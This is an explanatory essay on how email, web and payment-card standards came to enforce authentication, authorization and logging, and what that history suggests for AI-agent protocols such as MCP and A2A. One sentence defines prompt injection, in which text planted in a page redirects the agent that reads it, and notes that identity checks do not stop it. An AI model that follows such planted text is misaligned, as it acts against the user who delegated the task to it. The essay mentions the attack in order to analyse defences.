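# Protocol standards as points of control: email, the web, payment cards and AI agents

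## How a technical standard can become a means of control

A protocol is an agreed set of rules for how systems format and exchange messages. Mail servers follow one to pass along an email, and a shop's terminal follows another to ask a bank to approve a card payment. A standard is a protocol or specification that many parties follow. Some standards come from formal bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Others become standards through widespread use, which is why *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes the line between protocol and standard as blurred.

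Engineers usually write protocols to make machines work together, with little thought of policing anyone. But once most traffic follows a standard, the parties that run the main systems can use it to block spam, fraud and other abuse. This happened with email, the web and payment cards, though often decades after the protocol appeared. It has happened far less with robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages it asks automated visitors to leave alone. Companies are now releasing protocols for AI agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, websites or other software rather than only producing text. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. The older cases may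 help the makers of these protocols work out how to build in checks on identity, permission and record-keeping while the protocols are still easy to change.

Much of a standard's effect comes from its defaults, the settings that apply when nobody changes them. *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* surveyed 392 people online and reported that 91% of their home routers ran on default settings, even though most participants had set them up themselves. A safety feature that is off by default will protect few people, so the company that picks the default decides for nearly everyone.

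The idea that technical choices regulate people took shape around 2000. The basic internet protocols, TCP/IP, carry data between networks without reliably identifying who sent it. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that this design choice made online behaviour hard for governments to regulate, but that other designs could undo it, and that companies were already layering identification systems on top of TCP/IP. *Tussle in Cyberspace*, a 2002 paper by the engineers Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, pointed out that the parties who share the internet push for conflicting interests, and called for design principles that take this into account. The main thesis of Laura DeNardis's 2009 book *Protocol Politics*, according to the Internet Governance Lab, where DeNardis is faculty director, is that protocols are political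 as well as technical. Tusikov's *Chokepoints* examined the companies that refuse service. Congress dropped the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US bill to strengthen copyright and trademark enforcement online, after protests in January 2012, but a small group of corporations then put much of it into practice through private agreements.

### Evidence and refusal

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy one second-class train ticket from Paris to Lyon for Friday, for at most 80 euros. When the agent contacts the railway's booking system, three separate issues arise.

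Authentication is proving who or what is making a request. The railway needs to establish that the request comes from this agent, acting for this account holder, rather than from a stranger who has learned the account number. Authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do. Here the user has delegated to the agent, meaning given it limited authority to act in the user's place, and it may buy only one ticket, on one route, at one price. The agent might present these limits in an access token, a short piece of data showing that a program holds certain permissions. They don't allow the agent to cancel other bookings or read past journeys. Logging is keeping a record of who did what, when and on whose authority. For example, an entry might record that this agent bought the ticket at 10:02 on Tuesday, under a permission the user gave at 9:58.

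Any of these can fail while the others work. If the railway checks the agent's identity but ignores its limits, the agent can buy a first-class seat for 240 euros. If a thief steals the token, the permissions are still valid but the wrong party holds them. If the user disputes the purchase a month later and nobody kept a log, neither the railway nor the bank can tell whether the user, the agent or an intruder made it.

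The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the topics in much the same way. In February 2026 it sought comments on a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) listed identification, authorization, auditing and non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that a party cannot later deny what it did. It also asked about prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or document redirects the agent that reads it. Identity checks do little against prompt injection, because a misled agent could buy the wrong ticket under its own name, within its limits and with a complete log.

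A standard can therefore carry evidence of who sent a message, what its sender may do and what happened afterwards. Abuse stops only if an enforcer, such as a mailbox provider, a browser or a card network, refuses a request or message when that evidence is missing or bad. In Lessig's example, a driving licence certifies a name, an age and a right to drive, but it keeps no one off the road until a police officer asks to see it. Likewise, the railway could receive a valid token and sell the ticket to anyone without reading it. The designers of a protocol can make evidence easy to supply and hard to forge, but they seldom have the power to make anyone act on it.

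Evidence also gives the enforcer information about honest users, which reduces their privacy. Lessig described a narrow certificate that would let visitors to an adults-only site prove they were adults and reveal nothing else. Under the alternative, which Lessig called "one-card-shows-all", a lawyer who proves their right to practise also discloses their home address, age and citizenship. Which design people get depends on the incentives of those who write the code, and Lessig did not expect them to protect privacy unless customers or the law demanded it.

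### Who can refuse, and how much it hurts

Refusal matters most at a chokepoint, a point that most traffic must pass through, where a few parties can refuse it, and which is hard to get around. A small company that blocks a spammer protects its own staff but has little effect on the spammer. Tusikov's chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* explains that Visa, MasterCard and PayPal, however, can deprive a website of income by withdrawing their services, because their market share makes them hard to replace. Ortiz Freuler (2025), in *Infrastructural power*, uses the broader term "points of control" for any mechanism or junction in the internet that lets its holders restrict or shape the flow of information.

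Those who hold a point of control can use it for more than stopping abuse, and others can pressure them to do so. In *Governance by Infrastructure*, DeNardis and Musiani (2014) describe a shift from governing the internet's infrastructure to using that infrastructure to govern. The results include delegated law enforcement, surveillance and censorship. Tusikov studied eight agreements from 2010 to 2013 under which advertising, domain-name, marketplace, payment and search companies acted against sellers of counterfeit goods. The companies called the agreements voluntary, which Tusikov considers a deliberate misnomer because officials working with rights holders had pressed the companies to sign. However, she also found that the two sides shared financial and reputational interests.

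Four questions show how much control a standard gives in practice, whether it carries email, payments or the requests of AI agents.

- Who can refuse?
- On what evidence?
- Who bears the cost of abuse?
- How cheaply can the refused party come back?

Many small enforcers, each with its own policy on whom to refuse, leave gaps that a few large ones would close. But a few large enforcers can also shut out a legitimate business with a single mistake. How often such mistakes occur depends on the evidence the enforcers have. An enforcer that knows only the network address a message came from may have to choose between blocking everyone who shares the address and blocking nobody.

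Whether a company enforces a standard depends on what it loses by not enforcing it. A bank has more reason to pay for better checks if it must refund every stolen payment than if it can pass the loss to the shop. The party best placed to refuse a payment or message often doesn't bear the loss, so good evidence can go unused for years.

Suppose a fraudster earns 20 euros a day under a false identity, the enforcer takes three days to notice, and a new identity costs 10 euros. Each identity brings in 60 euros and leaves a profit of 50, so being refused is only a running cost for the fraudster. The fraud becomes unprofitable if the enforcer notices in less than half a day or if a new identity costs more than 60 euros. The enforcer can work to detect fraud faster, but someone else may set the price of an identity, such as a company that sells internet names or opens accounts.

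### Why useful checks spread slowly

Even a check that would benefit everyone can fail to spread because of network effects, which make a protocol more valuable to each user as more people use it. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose 1,000 servers each have their own operator. A new safety feature is worth 1 unit to an operator for every other server that also has it, and installing it costs 300 units once. If *n* other servers have the feature, an operator who installs it has a net gain of *n* − 300. The first adopter is therefore down 300 units, and with 200 adopters each is still down 101. An operator breaks even when 300 others have adopted, and if all 1,000 adopt, each is 699 units better off. Both no adoption and full adoption can last, because no operator gains by installing the feature alone or by dropping it once everyone has it.

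If free tools cut the cost of adopting to 100, the threshold also falls to 100. It falls further if a large receiver, an organization that takes in much of the traffic, starts to delay or reject messages from servers without the feature. If each operator who stays out loses 50 as a result, an operator compares *n* − 100 with −50 and breaks even when *n*, the number of other adopters, is 50. In general, the threshold is the cost of adopting minus the loss from staying out.

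| Cost of adopting | Loss from staying out | Other adopters needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the last row there is no threshold, so adopting is worthwhile even for an operator who expects no one else to adopt. If enough operators depend on one large enforcer, that enforcer can remove the threshold alone.

The Internet Architecture Board, a senior technical body for internet standards, has published similar reasoning without the numbers. In its study *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) warned that where costs come first and benefits grow with adoption, early adopters lose out if others don't follow. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, observed that the natural response is to delay, and listed remedies that include tax breaks, free software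 and regulation that makes not switching expensive. Another remedy is coordination. If 400 operators in the example agree to switch on the same day at the original cost of 300, each gains 99. Thaler credits the Internet Society, a non-profit organization, with much of the success of a 2012 launch event for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, because it got competing companies to move at about the same time.

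Real networks are less uniform than 1,000 identical servers. An operator who deals mainly with 50 partners cares about those 50, and a feature can become common in such a group long before it spreads further. BGP is the protocol that networks use to tell each other which routes lead where. Several secure versions of it existed by 2006, but hardly anyone used them. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) studies this problem with a more realistic model, in which internet providers adopt a secure version only when their incentives favour it.

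The example also assumes that the operator who pays is the one who benefits. If a check on an operator's outgoing messages protects only the recipients, the operator never breaks even, however many others install one. The operator then needs an outside reason to install the check, such as a receiver that will otherwise refuse its messages.

### Lock-in

A standard is locked in when so many parties depend on it that most of them would lose more than they would gain by changing it. For example, IPv6 became a standard in 1998 to replace IPv4, but Bucknall and colleagues report that it still serves only about half of internet users, partly because its incompatibility with IPv4 imposes high costs on early adopters.

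A small network can leave an old standard by switching everyone at once. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET, the US research network from which the internet grew, permanently disabled its old protocol and ran only on TCP/IP. Thaler calls such a "flag day" impractical or even impossible at large scale. The usual alternative is to run the old and new protocols side by side, which means maintaining both. The longer they overlap, the more new users may settle on the old one.

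The overlap creates a further problem for safety checks. If a system accepts both versions, an attacker can claim not to understand the stronger one. Similarly, an attacker can respond to a sender check by supplying no evidence at all. An enforcer that refuses every message without evidence also refuses honest people with old software, but one that accepts such messages lets attackers through too. Anyone who retrofits a check, or adds it to a protocol already in wide use, has to get through this period, which is shorter when fewer old systems exist. Bucknall and colleagues make this practical case for adding checks to agent protocols early by comparing those protocols with the internet's.

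## Email without a verified sender, 1982 to 2004

The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) is the set of rules mail servers use to pass messages to one another. Postel (1982) wrote in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* that its aim was to transfer mail reliably and efficiently. The protocol does not require senders to prove who they are.

### One delivery, command by command

Suppose a fraudster wants to email Anna, at anna@example.org, while posing as a bank. The fraudster's machine connects to the server that receives mail for example.org and sends four commands.

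| Command | What the fraudster supplies | What the receiving server has to check |
|---|---|---|
| HELO (greeting) | mail.bank.example, as the name of the sending machine | Nothing that ties the name to the machine |
| MAIL FROM | alerts@bank.example, as the address for error reports | Nothing that ties the address to the fraudster |
| RCPT TO | anna@example.org | Whether it can accept mail for Anna |
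| DATA | The message, including its From, To, Subject and Date lines | Nothing about who wrote it |

The server answers each command with a numeric code, such as 250 to accept or 550 to refuse. In Postel's example, Smith writes to three people at another host, which refuses the mail for Green because Green has no mailbox there. So the protocol tests whether the recipient exists, but has no such test for the sender.

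The fraudster has given two sender addresses. The one after MAIL FROM is the envelope sender, to which servers return mail they can't deliver. Anna sees the other one, in the From line, which the server treats like the rest of the message text. The fraudster chooses both, and they need not match. The server independently determines only the network address of the machine that connected to it.

Engineers knew about this weakness early. Leibzon (2005) reposted a proposal from about 1975 to treat a host as a reliable source of mail only if it restricted its network mail connection to authorized mail programs. When the subject came up on a mailing list, Crispin (1984) replied in *SMTP and authentication* that almost none of the machines on the network were secure enough for authentication: "Authentication does not exist, and cannot exist with the current hosts". Crispin also feared that strict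 checks would cut hosts off from one another. Another participant, John Covert, pointed out that anyone can post a paper letter with a false return address and a forged signature.

Those were fair arguments for the network of the time, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as a small, closed community of trusted users, mostly academics. A forger there had little to gain. Simplicity also helped SMTP spread. Jack Haverty, who worked on early network mail at MIT, remembered it in *SMTP History* (2022) as an interim step towards a more elaborate system. This is one person's memory after some 50 years, but SMTP did become permanent.

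### Closing the open relays

Most early mail servers were open relays, which accepted mail from anyone and passed it on to anyone. RIPE, a forum of European network operators, explained that this made email robust because one machine could make up for another's configuration errors. Administrators also left relays open so that people could still send mail when their own server was down.

Around 1997 Cyber Promotions began sending advertisements on a massive scale, according to Spamhaus' *The return of the open relays* (2013). Administrators blocked the company's network addresses, so it relayed its mail through other companies' servers. A spammer could send a relay one copy of a message with a long list of recipients, and the relay would send a copy to each. This saturated the internet connection of the relay's owner, who then had to spend hours cleaning up.

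The first remedy was to close the relays. Software makers changed their default settings so that a server accepted mail only if it was to or from the server's own users. Hoffman (2002), in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, measured the change for the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association, by trying to send a message through 500 randomly chosen servers on each of five occasions. The share that delivered it fell from 51.8% in January 1998 to 17.6% in July 1999 and 6.4% in January 2001, and in August 2002 only two of the 500 did.

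Spam still rose. Hoffman concluded that the amount of spam was not related to the number of open relays, but the survey does not fully support this. Its sample came from the addresses of subscribers to the consortium's own mailing lists, who were probably more careful than most. Spamhaus, which counted open relays across the internet, estimated that 200,000 to 250,000 were still active in 2002. Spammers also needed only a few of them. Lindberg's *Anti-Spam Recommendations* (1999) had warned that if 99% of servers refused to relay, spammers would find the other 1% or connect directly to each recipient's server.

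Honest users lost some convenience. Travellers now needed a way to log in to their home server to send mail through it from another network, and nobody could rely on a stranger's server as a backup.

### Blocklists and filters

Closing a relay mostly protected other people, so many administrators were slow to do it. Shared blocklists gave them a reason to act. Their operators published the network addresses of known open relays through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. When a machine at 203.0.113.7 connects, the receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers, adds the blocklist's name and looks up, for example, 7.113.0.203.list.example. If the directory has an entry, the server can refuse the mail before receiving any of its text.

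A listing also stopped honest mail from the same server. Spamhaus, which runs blocklists itself, reports that this is how many administrators learned that their relay was open. They then closed it and asked the list's operators to remove the address. Blocklists therefore worked partly by harming honest senders, although the new default settings arrived in the same years and their effect is hard to separate from that of the lists. By 2005 or 2006 open relays no longer mattered much, and most of the specialized lists had shut down. Some open relays later reappeared, and Spamhaus listed about 4,000 in 2012 and 2013.

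By then spammers had moved on, first to open proxies, which are misconfigured machines that pass on anyone's traffic, and in 2003 to home computers they had infected with viruses. On a typical day in June 2004 a single blocklist contained 1.2 million open proxies of one type and 1.4 million of another, as Laurie and Clayton reported in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). The MyDoom virus infected one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider that year, and the same rate worldwide would mean three million machines. Each address could be added to a blocklist, but the spammer had paid almost nothing for it and could soon get another.

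Content filters classify a message by its text, links and layout, so changing address does not help the spammer. Laurie and Clayton cite a 2003 test in which the best commercial filters cut spam to 6% of the volume of legitimate mail. They estimate that an average user was sent about 45 legitimate messages and 80 spam messages a day, so a filter that good would let through fewer than three of the 80. But spammers could rewrite their messages until they passed, for instance by misspelling words that filters searched for. And when a filter wrongly blocked a legitimate message, the recipient might never learn that it had been sent.

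### A price on every message

Spam is profitable because sending one more message costs almost nothing. Dwork and Naor wrote *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. The paper proposed making senders use computing time for each message instead of paying money.

Under their scheme the sender's computer must solve a puzzle built from the message, the time and the recipient's address. The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second for the recipient's computer to check. In one version the sender finds a square root modulo a very large prime number, which takes many multiplications, and the recipient squares the answer, which takes one. Solving a puzzle for one recipient doesn't help with the next. Someone who writes a few letters a day would hardly notice the delay, but a mailing to a million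 people would keep one computer busy for 116 days. For wanted bulk mail, such as a call for conference papers, a central authority would hold a secret shortcut and charge a fee to use it. Recipients could also exempt people they heard from often.

Five years later Back (1997), in *hash cash postage implementation*, released a working program that needed no central authority. The sender's computer must search for a string that contains the date and the recipient's name and whose hash, a short scrambled fingerprint of the data, matches a target in its first few binary digits. Each additional digit doubles the expected work. The recipient's computer checks the result immediately and records used strings so that none can be reused. Back thought that requiring 20 matching digits would put spammers out of business "overnight". The machine in Back's demonstration tried about 7,300 strings a second,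 so it would need about 144 seconds for each message, or four and a half years for a million messages. A spammer who controlled a million infected machines of that speed could send the same million messages in about 144 seconds.

Laurie and Clayton calculated how much computation each email would have to require and compared that with the volume of legitimate mail. They estimated that legitimate senders averaged 60 messages a day per computer, excluding mailing lists, which made up about 40% of legitimate mail.

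They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Hardware, electricity and connection cost about a dollar a day per machine, so a spammer with 100 machines who wants a profit of $100 a day has to take in two dollars a day from each. At the going rate of 0.005 cents a message, each machine has to send 40,000 messages a day, and a puzzle that takes 2.2 seconds per message is enough to prevent that. But if the puzzle made spam scarce, the price of sending it could rise. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents a message, and at that price an advertiser who makes one sale for every 33,000 or so messages spends about $33 per sale. A mortgage lead was worth $50, so some advertisers would still pay. At 0.1 cents, each machine has to send only 2,000 messages a day, so the puzzle has to take 43 seconds.

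"'Proof-of-Work' Proves Not to Work" then considered spammers who steal computing time. To bring spam down to 1% of legitimate mail, the world's spammers together could send no more than 250 million messages a day. If they used a million hijacked machines, each machine could send only 250 a day, so the puzzle solved for each message would have to take 346 seconds. An ordinary user's computer would then need almost six hours to send its 60 daily messages.

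Laurie and Clayton examined one day's outgoing mail from about 50,000 customers of the British provider to see how many honest people these limits would restrict.

| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer hijacks a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit per machine | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit as a multiple of honest average use | 8, if spammers' machines are four times faster | About 4 |
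| Honest customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers over the limit in some hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because many people turn on a computer shortly before they send mail, while a spammer's machine can work all night. Laurie and Clayton wanted the limit to exceed honest use by a factor of many thousands, but found a factor of four to eight. Some of their inputs are rough, especially the estimate of a million hijacked machines, but a higher estimate would have narrowed the gap further.

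The calculation already assumes that recipients accept all mail from their mailing lists without a puzzle. To make this exception safely, the recipient's server must verify that a message really comes from the list, and SMTP provides no way to do this. Dwork and Naor's exemption for frequent correspondents has the same problem, because a spammer can use a friend's address as the sender.

Cynthia Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable, according to an article on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure. Adam Back defended a narrower, optional use, in which attaching a solved puzzle helps a legitimate message get past a filter that might otherwise block it.

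### The law, and the missing sender

The US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003. The Act allowed unsolicited advertising by email but required senders to give truthful routing information, an honest subject line, a postal address and a way to opt out of further messages. Spammers who were already forging addresses had little reason to comply, and investigators had to identify them before they could enforce the Act.

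Congress also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to report on a national Do Not Email registry, similar to the list of telephone numbers that telemarketers may not call. Companies that answered the agency's request for designs were planning for 300 million to 450 million addresses (Datamation 2004). In June 2004 the FTC (2004) advised against the registry, concluding that it would fail to reduce spam, might increase it, and could not be enforced effectively. According to passages from the agency's report quoted in Holland's *FTC Says No to DNE Registry (for now)* (2004), spammers would probably have used the registry to check which addresses were real, and without authentication the agency would have been largely powerless to identify them.

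Meng Weng Wong founded SPF, a scheme for checking which machines may send a domain's mail. He told the trade magazine eWeek that do-not-call lists work because the telephone system has accountability, and that such a list for email would be "more like a do not break into my house list". The FTC wanted industry to agree first on a way to authenticate senders, and announced a summit on the subject for the autumn.

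### The failure of MARID

Engineers had worked on such a check for years. According to CircleID's *Sender ID*, Jim Miller proposed, in a 1997 message to the blocklist pioneer Paul Vixie, using the DNS to authenticate mail servers, and three draft designs followed in 2002. In all of these designs, the owner of a domain, such as bank.example, publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. The receiving server compares that list with the network address of the connecting machine, the only fact it does not rely on the sender to supply.

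In early 2004 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most internet standards, formed a working group called MARID to agree on one design. Its members disagreed about which sender address to check. SPF checked the envelope sender, which let a server refuse a message before receiving its text, but a fraudster could put their own domain in the envelope and still show Anna the bank's name. Microsoft proposed checking an address taken from the lines at the top of the message, which was closer to what Anna sees. The group tried to combine the two methods under the name Sender ID.

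Microsoft had applied for patents that covered its part. It offered a licence free of charge, but anyone who distributed the software had to sign an agreement with Microsoft and could not pass the rights on. These terms conflicted with free-software licences, which let every recipient of a program change it and hand it on. In early September 2004 the Apache Software Foundation, which developed the widely used spam filter SpamAssassin, and the Debian project, which produced a free operating system, rejected Microsoft's terms. Free software ran many of the internet's mail servers, so a check that it could not include would have had large gaps in coverage.

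The IETF closed the group on 22 September, only partly because of the licence. Its leaders said that members had disagreed from the start about what domains should publish and how servers should check it, and that having to weigh patents and licences had made the technical choice harder. When the FTC and NIST opened their summit on 9 November, the industry still had no agreed standard for checking a sender's domain.

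## Encrypted and certified web connections, 1994 to 2026

In 2004, when email still had no agreed way to check a sender, the web had been able to check a server for ten years. Netscape, an early browser maker, introduced HTTPS in 1994, and the IETF published a specification for it in 2000, but most websites did not use it until the late 2010s.

HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol, is the set of rules by which a browser requests a page and a web server returns it. It sends everything as readable text. If Anna visits bank.example over HTTP from a café, whoever runs the café's wireless network, or any other network along the way, can read her password, change the account number on a transfer, or answer in the bank's place with a copy of its login page. Anna's browser cannot detect any of this.

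Such tampering happens in practice. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) lists governments that monitor and censor traffic, internet providers that insert advertisements into pages, and network devices that add malicious code. Attackers can also exploit pages that contain nothing secret. A single HTTP request lets an attacker redirect a browser to a page of their choosing, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers have broken into people's devices this way.

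### How a browser checks a site

HTTPS carries the same messages as HTTP inside an encrypted connection, set up by a protocol now called Transport Layer Security (TLS). It depends on certificate authorities, organizations that browsers trust to confirm who controls a domain name. For Anna's bank it works like this:

1. The bank's server generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key, with which anyone can verify what the private key has signed.
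2. The bank asks a certificate authority for a certificate. The authority checks that the bank controls bank.example, for example by asking it to put a random code on the site. It then signs a file that ties the name to the public key.
3. Anna's browser connects, and the server sends the certificate. The browser checks that the name matches, that the certificate is in date, and that the signature comes from an authority on the browser's stored list.
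4. The server uses its private key to sign data from this particular connection. An impostor can copy the certificate, which is public, but can't produce this signature.
5. The browser and server agree on temporary keys and encrypt everything they send from then on. Networks in between can no longer read the messages or change them unnoticed.

They can still see how much data passes, and often the name of the site.

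The browser, not the certificate authority, decides whether Anna's page loads. The authority only supplies evidence in advance. If a check fails, the browser stops and shows a warning. Browser and operating-system makers also choose which authorities to trust. Their lists differ slightly, and according to Increment, a software magazine, they sometimes remove an authority for breaking the rules.

For two decades, browsers enforced certificate rules only on HTTPS pages and loaded plain HTTP pages without a warning. An attacker in the café could therefore keep Anna on HTTP and avoid the certificate check. A site can reduce this risk by sending an HTTP Strict Transport Security instruction, which tells the browser to use only HTTPS for that site in future. The instruction can't protect a first visit unless the browser already has the site on a built-in list. In 2025, 36% of mobile pages sent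 it, according to HTTP Archive's *Security*, a yearly chapter based on a crawl of the web.

### Why most sites went without

In 2015 browsers still loaded 55% to 70% of pages over HTTP. Felt, Barnes and colleagues tested servers in February 2017 for *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017) and found that 44% of 100 very popular sites, excluding Google's own, sent visitors to HTTPS by default. In a list of about a million sites, only 10% did so, although 40% could use HTTPS if a visitor requested it.

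Price was one obstacle. Aas and colleagues found that in 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one name, and $766 for one covering all the names under a domain. Cheaper certificates existed, but site owners had to find them in a confusing market.

Installation was another obstacle. An administrator had to generate keys with obscure commands, wait for the authority, configure the server, and repeat the work when the certificate expired, usually after a year. Even when the authority issued a certificate at once, installing it often took over an hour. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and that about 13% were set up so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. About 20% of certificates expired before their owners renewed them.

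These mistakes triggered browser warnings, so a site with flawed HTTPS could look worse to visitors than a site that had never tried it, which triggered none. Online shops had a reason to persist because the payment card industry required HTTPS for card transactions. Newspapers and blogs had little to gain, since the people at risk were their readers. Unlike the server operators in the earlier adoption example, the owners of these sites didn't need to wait for anyone else, because browsers already supported HTTPS, but they lacked a reason to pay for it.

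### Free certificates

Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that issues certificates free and automatically. It grew out of two projects that merged in 2013, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the other at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The service opened to the public in December 2015.

A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves control of the domain by completing a challenge such as publishing a code, installs the certificate and later renews it. Certificates last 90 days, partly to push owners to automate renewal. The issuer can afford to give certificates away only if no employee has to check each request. Charging for them would make automation much less useful, because renewals would stop whenever a credit card expired.

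Hosting companies gained the most from this, because they could now turn on HTTPS for all their customers without buying a certificate for each. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, and the website builder Squarespace both did so. Many site owners therefore got HTTPS through a changed default, without deciding to adopt it.

Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 consistently popular sites. The number without HTTPS fell from 62,142 in 2015 to 20,362 in January 2019, when 30,229 of the sites had Let's Encrypt certificates. Some of those 30,229 had probably switched from paid certificates, but even if none had, at least 11,500 newly secured sites were using another authority. Free certificates therefore explain much of the rise in HTTPS, but not all of it. Felt and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt and the publishing platforms mainly with the growth among less popular sites. For top sites,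 they point to public demand after reports of surveillance and tampering, and to new browser features that work only over HTTPS.

### Browser warnings and a federal order

In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an HTTP page. In July 2018 Chrome began labeling every HTTP page "Not Secure". Before that date, the share of those 100 popular sites using HTTPS by default had already risen from 24% to 44% in one year, so the label cannot have caused that rise.

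It was also a weak penalty. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people often overlook the label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. It never appears when an HTTP address immediately redirects to an HTTPS one, although an attacker can intercept the connection at that moment.

In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users by default for permission before opening an HTTP connection to a public site. Google had offered this as an optional setting in 2022, then turned it on in spring 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports early data showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Chrome does not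 ask users again about a site they visit at least every two weeks. It exempts local addresses such as 192.168.0.1, the usual address of a home router, because thousands of devices share that address and no authority can verify who owns it.

If Chrome had asked users to confirm before opening every HTTP page in 2015, it would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, and most people would soon have clicked through the warnings without reading them. Chrome could be strict once cheap certificates had made the warnings rare. Users can still choose to continue, so Chrome makes insecure sites less convenient to reach but does not block them.

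In June 2015 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to put all their public websites on HTTPS by the end of 2016. According to 18F (2017), a software team within the government, the share of executive-branch .gov domains using HTTPS rose from a clear minority to a clear majority after the order. Free certificates became available during the same period and may explain some of the increase. But private companies could get them too, and the agencies overtook the private sector, so the order probably had an effect of its own. It applied only to federal agencies, and most of the world's websites were not under any authority that could give a similar order.

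### How much of the web uses HTTPS now

HTTP Archive found in 2025 that 98.8% of requests from mobile browsers and 97.3% of mobile home pages used HTTPS. In Chrome, the share of page loads over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has changed little since. Thompson and colleagues reported that in late 2025 the Chrome share, excluding local sites, was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and above 99% on Android and Mac.

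Counting sites gives a lower figure, because popular sites account for most browsing. For *Top 1 Million Analysis*, Helme (2026) requested a million popular sites over HTTP in June 2026. Of the 819,002 that responded, 658,038 (80%) redirected to HTTPS, compared with 62,043 in 2015. Some of the rest support HTTPS without requiring it. Firefox's figures also put the worldwide share of encrypted page loads at about 80%, according to ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt. ISRG suspects that much of the remainder is traffic inside private networks, but knows little else about it.

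### Catching bad certificate authorities

Any authority on a browser's list can, in principle, vouch for any domain. Security for every site therefore depends on the most careless authority.

In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not disclose it. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept connections from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The interception came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome. The warning appeared because DigiNotar was not on Chrome's built-in list of authorities allowed to certify Google's domains. Other browsers had accepted the certificate. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days,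 and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

Google had caught the fraud because it also made a browser. Other site owners had no way to learn that a stranger held a certificate in their name. *Mission Accomplished?* (Amann, Gasser and colleagues, 2017) describes several additions to HTTPS prompted by break-ins like this one. One of them, Certificate Transparency, opens certificate authorities to audit. Ben Laurie, who had helped show that computing puzzles would not stop spam, was one of its designers at Google.

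Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs. Log operators can add certificates but cannot remove them unnoticed. Before issuing a certificate, the certificate authority sends a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. The authority attaches the receipts to the certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that arrives without enough of them. Chrome has required receipts for all new certificates since 2018.

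Each log computes a hash of every certificate, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on up to a single value for the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry changes that value, which outsiders have already recorded, so the logs are hard to falsify. A checker needs only about 30 hashes to confirm that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one, because halving a billion about 30 times leaves one.

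An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but browsers will accept it only if it is published in a log, where the domain's owner can find it. Symantec's problems surfaced this way in September 2015, when Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that Thawte, a Symantec brand, had issued without Google's knowledge. Symantec said that employees had created it during testing. It first reported 23 such test certificates, but further searches turned up 164 more for other owners' domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

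Google ordered Symantec to log all its new certificates. After outsiders found more improperly issued certificates in early 2017, Google and Mozilla decided to stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec disputed how serious the findings were, and sold its certificate business to another certificate authority, DigiCert, the same year.

Chrome withdrew trust in Symantec's certificates in stages up to October 2018, which gave site owners time to replace them. Removing Symantec at once, as browser makers had done with DigiNotar, would have put warnings on many sites whose owners had done nothing wrong. Among the 141,000 sites that Aas and colleagues followed, 17,215 had certificates from the Symantec, GeoTrust or Thawte brands in January 2018 and 561 a year later. DigiCert's count rose from 7,419 to 20,811 over the same period. An authority with many customers is harder to punish quickly,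 even for a company as powerful as Google.

### What a certificate does not show

A certificate shows that the server Anna has reached belongs to whoever controls the domain name, but not that this person is honest. A fraudster can register bank-login.example, obtain a free certificate in minutes, and pass every check described above with a copy of the bank's page. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites (fake pages that collect passwords) used HTTPS by 2019.

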